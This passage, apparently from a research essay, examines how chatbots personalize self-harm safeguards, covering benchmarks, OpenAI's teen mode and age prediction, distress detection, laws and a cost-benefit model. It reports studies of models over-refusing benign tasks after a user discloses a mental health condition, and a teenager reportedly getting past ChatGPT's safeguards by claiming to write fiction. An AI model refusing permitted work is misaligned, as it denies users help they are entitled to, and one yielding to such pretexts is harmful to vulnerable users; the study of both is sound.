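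Preference is a reasonable target when the aim is to let people avoid things. An adult who doesn't want to see self-harm shouldn't have to prove that it would injure them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained a system that recommends films and games in this way. A language model reads a conversation and infers what the person is sensitive to, which can include a history of self-harm. For films, the system then checks parental guides and warning tags that viewers have contributed to a website:

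risk = the larger of (severity score from the parental guide, 1 if the film has a matching warning tag)

A tag for self-harm or suicide therefore rules a film out. The system recommended up to 96.5 percent fewer unsuitable titles than the comparison system that made the best recommendations. But the rule can't distinguish a film that ends in suicide from one about getting through a suicidal crisis if both have the tag. The second film might be better for the fifteen-year-old, since stories of recovery seem to help people with suicidal thoughts the most.

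Lei and colleagues recommend that anyone using their method set a "Universal Safety Floor" that no profile can lower for objectively harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material. They also want systems to rely on settings that users choose rather than on automated inference, to avoid stereotyping people by their demographics. That would rule out guessing users' limits from their age, religion and health, as the researchers did to build Sage. They also ask platforms to keep personalization from leaving people in visual "echo chambers", where they see only a narrow range of images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, adds that companies or governments could misuse such profiles for mass surveillance, and that a wrong risk level could seriously harm a user who poses no danger.

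### Giving a chatbot the user's background

A developer can personalize a chatbot without an adapter by putting the user's profile in its prompt. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether this improves the chatbot's answers. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about relationships, health, money and other personal matters. Half come from Reddit posts, and the researchers generated the other half with a language model.

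Each scenario combines a question with up to ten facts about the person asking it: age, gender, marital status, profession, finances, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. Six language models answered each question with and without these facts. Including the facts raised the mean safety score from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5, and every model improved.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers, and it always saw the full profile, even when the model that wrote the answer had not. Each score is the average of three ratings, which measure how well the answer recognizes risks, shows empathy and fits the person. A model can hardly fit its answer to facts it has never seen, so the scoring method guarantees some of the improvement that comes from seeing the profile.

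GPT-4o also extracted the facts from the Reddit posts, wrote the questions for the generated scenarios and was one of the six models tested. This could have biased the scores, although they correlated closely with human ratings on a sample of 350 cases (0.92). The human raters also judged how safe the answers seemed. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented users who receive the same sympathetic reply, after which one feels better and the other takes his own life. The benchmark does not record outcomes for any users.

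The PENGUIN benchmark gave the models profiles that it treated as true, and it didn't test what happens when a profile is wrong. The gain of 1.2 points therefore shows the value of correct information. A system that had to infer the profile would probably gain less, and it could do worse than a system with no profile. If a chatbot wrongly inferred that the novelist was well, it might leave out a caution that it would give to a stranger.

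Chatbots will rarely know this much about a user. Only about 0.4 percent of the Reddit posts contained at least seven of the ten facts, even though the researchers told GPT-4o to count subtle hints. To fill in the profiles, they also told it to make a reasonable guess when a post did not state a fact directly, so some of the "true" profiles are partly guesswork.

In a test on 1,000 scenarios, the researchers gave the models one fact about the user at a time. The mean score was 3.12 with no facts, 3.97 when the models knew the user's mental health, 3.90 with current emotion and 3.83 with history of self-harm. Gender raised it only to 3.33. The most useful facts are also the hardest to keep accurate, since emotions can change within hours and many people hide suicidal thoughts.

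### Asking for the missing facts

Instead of guessing, a chatbot can ask. Wu and colleagues built an agent called RAISE that looks for the most useful set of facts U within a limit of B questions:

maximize Safety(request, U), where U contains at most B facts

Before anyone uses the agent, a program tries asking questions in many different orders on sample requests and saves the orders that lead to the highest-scoring answers. When a user sends a request, the agent finds similar saved requests and asks the questions that worked best for them. After each reply, a language model judges whether the agent has enough information to answer safely, and if not, the agent asks another question.

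The mean score rose from 2.86 without the agent to 3.56 when the model could ask questions until it judged that it knew enough, and to 3.77 when it also used the saved orders. The full agent asked 2.7 questions on average. Most of the gain came from recognizing that information was missing, and the search for the best order added much less.

Asking avoids some of the problems of a stored profile, because the answers are recent and users know what they have told the system. But Wu and colleagues tested RAISE on the benchmark's profiles, so the test did not include users who lie, skip questions or close the app. They also acknowledge that they treated every question as equally burdensome. Most people would give their age more readily than their history of self-harm.

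### When a user discloses a mental health condition

Honest disclosure may disadvantage users in other ways. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 multi-step tasks that required software tools, in harmful and benign versions. Each model received the task alone, then with a short description of an ordinary user (a project coordinator who likes films), and finally with the same description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

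The table shows how often some of the models refused:

| Model and type of task | Task alone | With description | With description and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benign | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, benign | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, benign | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

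Every model refused more harmful tasks in the last condition than in the first, but several also refused more benign tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused almost every harmful task, so nearly all of its additional refusals were of benign ones.

The disclosure may explain only part of this. After Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons, adding the disclosure did not reliably increase refusals for any model, on either benign or harmful tasks. The total rise from the first condition to the last was statistically reliable for two models on benign tasks and two on harmful ones. Some models therefore seem to become more cautious when they learn anything personal about the user. Yildirim warns against assuming that stigma is the cause, because the models might be treating the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability or reacting to a keyword.

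These were general tasks, not requests for stories about self-harm, and developers have since released newer models. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to tighten safeguards for vulnerable users, because refusing a benign task protects nobody and gives the user a reason to say less next time. People who turn to chatbots for mental health support may feel a refusal especially strongly. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews, describes refusal as an experience that begins with the user's expectations and continues after the refusal itself.

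Personal information can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how harmless details in a chatbot's memory can lead it to treat a harmful request as legitimate. This might happen, for example, after months of conversation about a novel.

A system can tighten safeguards without refusing to answer. *SaplingGuard* (2026) uses an adolescent's profile to assess the risk of a prompt, then rewrites the prompt before a chatbot answers it. In tests with ten starting profiles and nine models, the share of harmful responses fell from 17.1 to 5.3 percent. This drop can't be attributed to the profile alone, because the system also draws on a store of safety knowledge and rewords the prompt.

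### Real users and real conversations

Two other studies came closer to studying real users, though both concern advice rather than depictions of self-harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then rated chatbots' answers to health and money questions, with and without seeing the client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored 5 out of 7 without the profile and 3 with it. For the least vulnerable, the health scores hardly changed and the financial scores tended to rise when the judge saw the profile.

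The researchers also asked regular chatbot users which facts they would mention when seeking advice. Their choices largely matched what the professionals considered important. But adding up to five of these facts to the question raised the scores for highly vulnerable clients only from 3 to almost 4. A user who volunteers a few relevant details may therefore still get an answer that doesn't suit them. What people say they would disclose may differ from what they actually disclose. Also, no experts checked the AI judge's scores.

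For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated each answer twice, first by itself and then with a list of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

Judged without the user's history, 21 to 26 percent of the conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Including the history raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were then judged unsafe for the person asking. The increase was largest for fitness advice, followed by emotional well-being. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone who has had an eating disorder.

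This is the best evidence that ordinary users tell chatbots things that should change the answer. One of the researchers read a sample of conversations and found a concrete fault in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. This check could not show how many risky answers the judge had missed. The sample came from a crowdsourcing site and doesn't represent the four countries.

The profiles also never drop old information. The researchers asked for lasting traits and patterns, but these included the user's mental state, and the list attached to each conversation combined everything from the earlier ones. A person who was depressed in 2023 and well by 2026 could still count as vulnerable, which would make a chatbot too cautious.

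Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their scores as measures of risk, not actual harm. They had each person's complete ChatGPT history but no record of what people did after reading the answers. A future study could ask participants to donate their histories and answer questions about their health, then check whether those who received high-risk answers fared worse than similar people who did not.

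## What do deployed chatbots infer about users, and what do they change?

ChatGPT uses much cruder information about its users than the research prototypes do. OpenAI's systems estimate whether a user is under 18 and look for signs that the user is in danger. ChatGPT responds more cautiously if the user seems to be either. Neither check measures how susceptible the user is to a particular story.

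### Stated age

Users give their age when they create a ChatGPT account. Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that this version has stronger protections in areas such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It uses the same underlying model with different settings, extra instructions and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about a high-risk conversation.

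OpenAI's original plan, from September 2025, was stricter. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. In practice, ChatGPT has discussed suicide and self-harm with testers posing as teenagers for up to an hour. This is probably better than the plan, as long as the conversation leads the fifteen-year-old in crisis toward help, because a refusal would leave her without an answer.

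A stated age is reliable only if the user is honest. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT never asked the institute's testers to prove their age. Unless another signal reveals her age, a fifteen-year-old who enters an adult's birth date gets the adult rules, which allow help with a story that depicts suicide.

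### Predicted age

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026 to identify accounts that may belong to people under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day the person is active, changes in their use over time and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, also lists the general topics a user talks about. If the model's prediction is that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces several kinds of content, including depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it also applies these protections when it is not confident about someone's age.

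If the model classifies an adult as a teenager, they can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. Without verification, the prediction can change, so OpenAI may move an adult's account to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, but Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. If that rate applied to teenagers who had entered an adult birth date, about 12 in every 100 would keep the adult rules. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults ended up in teen mode and worried about giving up privacy to get out.

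OpenAI could catch more teenagers by requiring less evidence before it treats someone as a minor, but it would then treat more adults as minors. Those adults are more likely to correct the mistake than teenagers treated as adults, who have a reason to keep quiet about their access.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how the Institute's testers tried to trigger the age predictor. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied that people differ a lot at that age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

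OpenAI replied in *Not safe for kids*, an Axios report (Fried, 2026), that it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime, users get some extra protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test lasted only one week, so the accounts might have switched later, but it shows that a child can state her age plainly and still have an adult account a week later. One reason not to act on a single statement is that a novelist may write in the voice of a 13-year-old, but two weeks is a long time for someone in crisis.

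Even a perfect age predictor would not distinguish an adult novelist from an adult in crisis. There is so little experimental evidence on age that age is at best a rough stand-in for susceptibility.

### The current conversation

ChatGPT also checks what users write for signs of distress. If it finds signs of danger, it may refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to a crisis line. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. These models work through a problem before they answer, and the company says they follow safety rules more consistently.

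OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

Such a low base rate makes detection difficult. Suppose a detector caught 90 percent of these users and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else. For every million users, the result would be:

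- users with explicit signs: 1,500, of whom the detector flags 1,350
- all other users: 998,500, of whom it flags 9,985
- positive predictive value: 1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12 percent

These rates are invented because OpenAI's report gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of unsafe conversations requires accepting some false alarms. Its 0.15 percent estimate, or 1,500 users per million, may include false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce nearly 1,000 per million users, two-thirds as many as OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

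OpenAI has published more about the quality of ChatGPT's answers than about the accuracy of its detection. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians also found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations in which the models were likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

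These scores measure how closely the answers follow OpenAI's rules, and nobody checked what happened to the users. Clinicians who rated answers about suicide and other mental health problems agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Detectors seem to work best when people are explicit. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions in young people. A chatbot might need to recognize those conditions to estimate a user's susceptibility, because psychiatric patients' reactions to a hopeful story seemed to depend on their diagnosis.

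A detector may also find the right signs but misjudge them. OpenAI has said that when content gets past its blocks, it is usually because a classifier underestimates how serious the content is. And if the fifteen-year-old asks for a story without mentioning herself, the detector has almost no evidence about her. Many people deny suicidal thoughts even to a clinician, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a user is well, and even weaker evidence about how a story would affect that user.

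### Stored memory

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. They are meant to help ChatGPT connect, for example, a user's mention of suicidal thoughts with an innocent-looking question in a new chat the next day. ChatGPT consults the notes only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them separate from the general memory that personalizes answers.

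OpenAI deletes the summaries after a limited time and consulted clinicians about how long ChatGPT should consider them. A time limit fits the evidence that a person's state can change within hours, although OpenAI doesn't say how long the limit is.

In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent in long single conversations and by 39 percent across separate conversations. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, and the second would leave far fewer failures. The tests used conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, so they don't show how often the system misses real users who are at risk.

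The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for accuracy. If a summary wrongly records that the novelist is suicidal, ChatGPT may treat his next chapter as a warning sign, and he is unlikely to know why. OpenAI found that in ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

Safety summaries only make ChatGPT more cautious. OpenAI does not describe any notes that a user has coped well with self-harm content, or any plan to relax safeguards because of such notes.

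### The business that deploys the model

Many people use a chatbot through another company's product. That company may know that its users are nurses, schoolchildren or novelists, and can say so in the model's instructions. The model then has information about the users as a group without inferring anything about each one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these companies operators. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the models should behave and who can change their defaults. Operators can adjust many defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, for example by allowing depictions of violence in a product for writing fiction. Claude can still withhold such depictions if the user appears to be a minor. It should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions.

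Users have less control than operators, but they can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to loosening a safeguard for an individual, but the user has to ask for it, and it removes only a suggestion that many people find irritating. Under the constitution, Claude should also examine requests to loosen a default more carefully than requests for extra caution.

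An operator's description of its users can be accurate for most of them but wrong for a user at risk. Some members of a platform for novelists will be in crisis, and nobody checks that everyone on a site for nurses is a nurse. Anthropic's rules partly address this by letting signs in the conversation override the operator's permission.

Other companies set fixed limits for everyone or for everyone under a certain age. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out giving instructions for suicide or self-harm to any user. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters for entertainment and companionship, barred teenagers from parts of its service in late 2025 and announced plans for a separate service for younger users. This meant it did not have to decide which teenagers could cope with its original product.

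### No category for resilient users

These policies loosen safeguards by age, purpose or kind of product, and none does so because the company has judged a particular adult to be resilient. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, ChatGPT should balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy when talking to adults. With teenagers, it should also protect them from harmful topics and encourage them to seek support in the real world.

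OpenAI justifies helping adults with fiction about suicide on the grounds of freedom, which its 2025 statement describes as treating adults like adults. That principle allows the novelist to have his story even if it might upset him. OpenAI therefore does not need to predict that he will be fine, and it could not do so from a selfie that only confirms his age.

ChatGPT assesses individual users only when something seems wrong, so it helps the bereaved father with his story unless it flags something he writes as a sign of danger. More accurate distress detection would not show whether the default for adults is safe enough.

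### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media published its test on October 7, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and August and again after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, sending more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

Fried reports that ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists considered necessary. According to Fowler, who works with the Institute, the share of these responses that named a crisis line fell from 33 to 23 percent, and the share that referred the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. However, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers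 to talk to a trusted adult.

The teen settings may not have caused the decline. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. Answers in the new version were also about half as long, which leaves less room for a phone number. The Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset shows more crisis resources appearing for users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the Institute sent the same prompts before and after the launch, while the number of times ChatGPT shows a crisis line in actual use also depends on how many teenagers bring up suicide.

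To test parental alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then played one of four invented teenagers for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. One was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders, and all described their situation explicitly.

| Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Crisis conversations of up to an hour | None |
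| One account before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, after three hours and three days |
| One account after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour |

The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than how serious a message is. AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. OpenAI told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. It added this to its help page only after seeing the Institute's draft.

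The delay could explain much of the result. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked to parents' accounts for much longer, so the test can't easily separate the two explanations. Among the new accounts, only those linked for more than three hours could help do so. The Institute says there were some, and that they produced no alerts either, but it doesn't say how many. Its conclusion about account history is weak if there were only two or three, and much stronger if there were eight or nine.

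Even when no alert was sent, ChatGPT may also have detected a crisis and changed its answers without reaching the threshold for contacting a parent. The difference hardly matters to a parent who relies on the alerts. In the Institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. OpenAI helps fund the group, as AsiaOne notes, but such a harsh rating is unlikely to reflect favoritism toward the company. The rating is partly due to a strict standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires a system to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures, on the grounds that a single miss can be fatal. A system that loosened safeguards for users it judged to be at low risk would need to meet a standard at least as high.

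### What the law requires for each group

The UK's Online Safety Act divides users mainly by age. Social media services within its scope must keep children from seeing content that encourages suicide or self-harm or gives instructions for it. The largest services must offer adults tools they can use to see less of such content. In 2024 Ofcom told chatbot companies that the Act applies to services that let users share AI-generated content with one another, and to chatbots that search the web. A private story that a chatbot writes without searching the web fits poorly into either group.

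California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs. Its main rule on suicide, which covers users of every age, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. The procedure must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

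SB 243 makes it legally risky to loosen safeguards for adults, because a court might have to decide whether a short story that depicts self-harm is the kind of content a company must prevent. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures won't include users whose distress went unnoticed.

OpenAI also faces lawsuits about its existing safeguards. Fowler writes that by early October 2026, at least a dozen suits alleged that ChatGPT had fueled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

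## When would relaxing safeguards for users judged resilient be justified?

Some families have sued OpenAI over safeguards they considered too weak, and some customers have canceled their subscriptions because the safeguards became too strict. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Soon Roll Back Some Of Its Most Controversial Changes*. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he expected new tools to let the company "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that he later said its strict mental health policies would not change. The plan mainly concerned ChatGPT's personality and erotica for verified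 adults, and the adult version still had no launch date as of September 2026.

### The case for loosening

An adult can buy a novel that depicts a suicide without anyone asking about their mental health. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman compared ChatGPT's rules to film ratings, which protect children while leaving adults free to choose. A novelist who may read such a scene in a book also has a reasonable claim to a chatbot's help in writing one.

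Writers sometimes need to describe self-harm in more than vague terms. A novel in which every injury happens offstage may make self-harm seem cleaner than it is, and the writer may want readers to be repelled by it. Researchers also need AI models that will read and summarize people's accounts of self-harm, for example to study what those people ask for.

People who want to talk about their own lives may have the strongest claim to relaxed safeguards. They include the bereaved father and, perhaps, a woman who stopped self-harming ten years ago and is now writing a memoir. Past self-harm is among the best predictors of future self-harm, so a system that scored resilience would probably give her a low score. She would then face the tightest restrictions on a subject she knows better than most people.

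Many people bring such subjects to a chatbot because they don't want to raise them with anyone else. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About a third feared that other people would judge them, a third had no professional or friend available, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. Afterwards, 60 percent took a step the researchers considered positive: 22 percent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to someone they knew.

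These figures can't show that the chatbots helped, because the survey had no comparison group and recruited people through a mental health charity's website and newsletter. Only four of the 53 said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. But the survey suggests that a refusal can cut off a conversation that might have led to other help.

### What refusals do to people

Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* described feeling ashamed, angry or abandoned when a chatbot refused to continue. When one user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He then began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user switched to a different company's chatbot, so a strict safeguard may lead users to continue the conversation on a system with weaker safeguards.

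One man was angry when ChatGPT responded with a refusal and told him to seek help, but he later decided that the refusal had been right. The researchers asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both near the midpoint of 4. Most of the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so a typical refusal may do less harm than these ratings suggest.

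Chatbots often end a refusal with a crisis line number. None of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One respondent became frustrated by the repetition and went to sleep. Crisis lines reduce immediate risk among people who call, but people who are given the number may not call.

### Refusing less does not make answers safer

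If refusals can do harm, an obvious remedy is to train models to refuse less. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested this on eight models, using 3,247 social media posts that mostly expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions:

1. The model saw only the post.
2. The model also saw a label describing the post, such as a note that it concerned self-harm.
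3. The model saw the post and a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and helping the person find support.
4. The model saw the post, the label and the protocol.

Another AI model then checked each answer for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the label lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of refusing or deflecting from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, but the share of its answers with at least one fault rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent.

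The protocol worked much better. Even without the label, it significantly reduced faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and lowered refusals in the models that refused most. With both the label and the protocol, 1.9 to 3.3 percent of answers to the Reddit posts had a fault.

Goel and colleagues also altered two models directly. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and found a direction d that was associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from the model's internal state h:

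new h = h − (h · d) d

The change cut Llama's refusals from 34.0 to 0.3 percent on a sample of Reddit posts that it had often refused, but the share of answers with faults rose from 48.2 to 71.9 percent. The model seems to have processed many expressions of distress like requests for something harmful, and blocking that reaction did not produce good answers.

These results bear on personalization because the label is information about the person, while the protocol gives instructions for responding to anyone. The label alone didn't make the models safer, and most of the improvement was possible without it. The evidence is limited because most of the models were small, the protocol and the list of faults probably reward similar behavior, and nobody measured how the answers affected people. The posts were also disclosures, not requests for fiction.

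Instructions that improve how a model refuses may also make it refuse more often. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, wrote instructions that tell a model to decline warmly, suggest a small coping step, offer sources of help and close with some hope. With these instructions, an AI judge's average score for the model's answers to risky requests rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Part of this gain was to be expected, because two of the four scoring criteria rewarded refusing and offering outside help, which the instructions told the model to do.

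The same instructions also made the model refuse 24.0 percent of a set of safe requests that looked dangerous, up from 13.2 percent, so the novelist might find the chatbot kinder but get help with his chapter less often. A version trained on the researchers' examples refused only 3.6 percent of the safe requests, but it also refused just 17 percent of similar requests that were unsafe, compared with 59 percent for the original model.

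### When the benefits outweigh the harm

Suppose loosening a safeguard gives each user a benefit b, such as a better chapter, but seriously harms a share q of them. If each serious harm is as bad as h, measured in the same units as the benefit, the average result for each user is:

b − q × h

Loosening pays only if this is above zero, which means that the harm must be less than 1/q times the benefit:

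h ÷ b < 1 ÷ q

Nobody knows q. As a rough stand-in, take the share of people who will need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. In the earlier example of a million adults, a test about as accurate as the pooled models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed gives these thresholds:

| Group | Stand-in for q | Loosening pays if one serious harm is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 11.3% | 9 times the benefit |
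| Everyone | 1.5% | 67 times the benefit |
| Cleared by the test | 0.8% | 124 times the benefit |

Flagging a user lowers the threshold by a factor of 7.5, while clearing a user raises it by less than a factor of two. If a company thinks one serious harm is 30 times as bad as losing the benefit, it should loosen safeguards for people in general but not for those the test flags, so the flag changes its decision. If it thinks the harm is 1,000 times as bad, it should not loosen safeguards for anyone, including users the test clears. Clearing a user changes the decision only if the ratio is between 67 and 124.

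The right ratio is hard to name, but an injury that needs hospital treatment is surely far more than 124 times as bad as a slightly less vivid scene. The benefit b includes only what the looser version adds. ChatGPT's default already lets adults have stories that depict suicide, so the novelist would gain only some extra graphic detail.

### How the unknown share changes the answer

Future self-harm is a poor stand-in for q. Most people who will harm themselves would do so without the story, so the true share could be much smaller. If exposure raised everyone's risk for one month by 13 percent, the figure borrowed from celebrity suicides, the thresholds would be about 92 times as high, or roughly 820 for flagged users, 6,200 for everyone and 11,500 for cleared users. A company with a ratio of 1,000 should then relax safeguards for everyone except flagged users.

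Uncertainty about q therefore affects the decision far more than the test does. Switching between two reasonable guesses about q changes the threshold by a factor of 92, while clearing a user changes it by a factor of 1.9. Better evidence about the average effect of such stories would help a company more than modestly better risk scores.

Even that factor of 1.9 assumes that exposure multiplies everyone's risk equally. If susceptibility is unrelated to baseline risk, clearing a user does not change the threshold. If people at low baseline risk are more susceptible, as in the earlier example of students and former patients, clearing selects the more susceptible people and lowers the threshold.

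Even if a company loosened safeguards for 10,000 people and none came to serious harm, q could still plausibly be as high as 0.03 percent, which gives a threshold of about 3,300. To establish that limit, the company would need to know what happened to all 10,000 people.

Withholding content can also cause serious harm. If a refusal would seriously harm a share r of users, for example by ending a conversation that would have led them to help, the average result becomes:

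b − (q − r) × h

With q at 1.5 percent and r at 1 percent, the threshold rises from 67 to 200. If r is at least as large as q, relaxing safeguards is justified however severe the harm is. This condition is most plausible for conversations about distress and stories of recovery, and much less plausible for a graphic scene.

### Information on methods

Relaxing safeguards is much harder to justify for information on methods. The novelist gains little from a procedure that his readers could follow, and a person in crisis who gets one may die. Even if the system correctly judges a user to be resilient, that user can send the answer to somebody who is not, or post it where anyone can read it.

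Some people, such as toxicologists and emergency doctors, need technical information. Their case for access depends on their job, which an employer or a professional database can confirm, rather than on their resilience. A toxicologist who has had depression may still need the information, and a system's judgment that a novelist is resilient doesn't increase his need for it.

A model can withhold the method and still discuss everything else in the request. Goel and colleagues recommend this approach for people who disclose suicidal thoughts, with firm limits on instructions and continued attention to the person. Models may not do this reliably on related subjects. In an evaluation of how language models handle questions about eating disorders, *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) classed 64.3 percent of the responses as total refusals and only 0.24 percent as partial ones. A model that either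 complies fully or refuses fully would give the memoir writer too much or nothing.

### Objections to judging resilience

Users can lie about themselves. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports a lawsuit's allegation that a teenager got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing a story. Altman has suggested that ChatGPT should refuse such requests from people in fragile mental states, even when they say the requests are for fiction or medical research, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. That would stop some deception, but also block an honest memoir writer whom the system classified as fragile.

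Deception also weakens the case for clearing users, and people who badly want the restricted content have the most reason to learn how to pass the test. Suppose a third of the people it would have flagged learned to pass, and their risk was the same as that of the people it still flagged. The cleared group would then contain 10,000 future cases among 955,600 people, and the threshold would fall from 124 to 96.

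The best response to users who may lie about themselves is to make less depend on what they claim. If everyone can get a story that leaves out methods of self-harm, someone who falsely claims to be a novelist gains nothing. Lying becomes dangerous only when the claim unlocks something more harmful, and a resilience score would give users that kind of reason to lie.

A score can also go out of date within hours. A company could check again before each sensitive request, but it would then be assessing the person's current state rather than their resilience.

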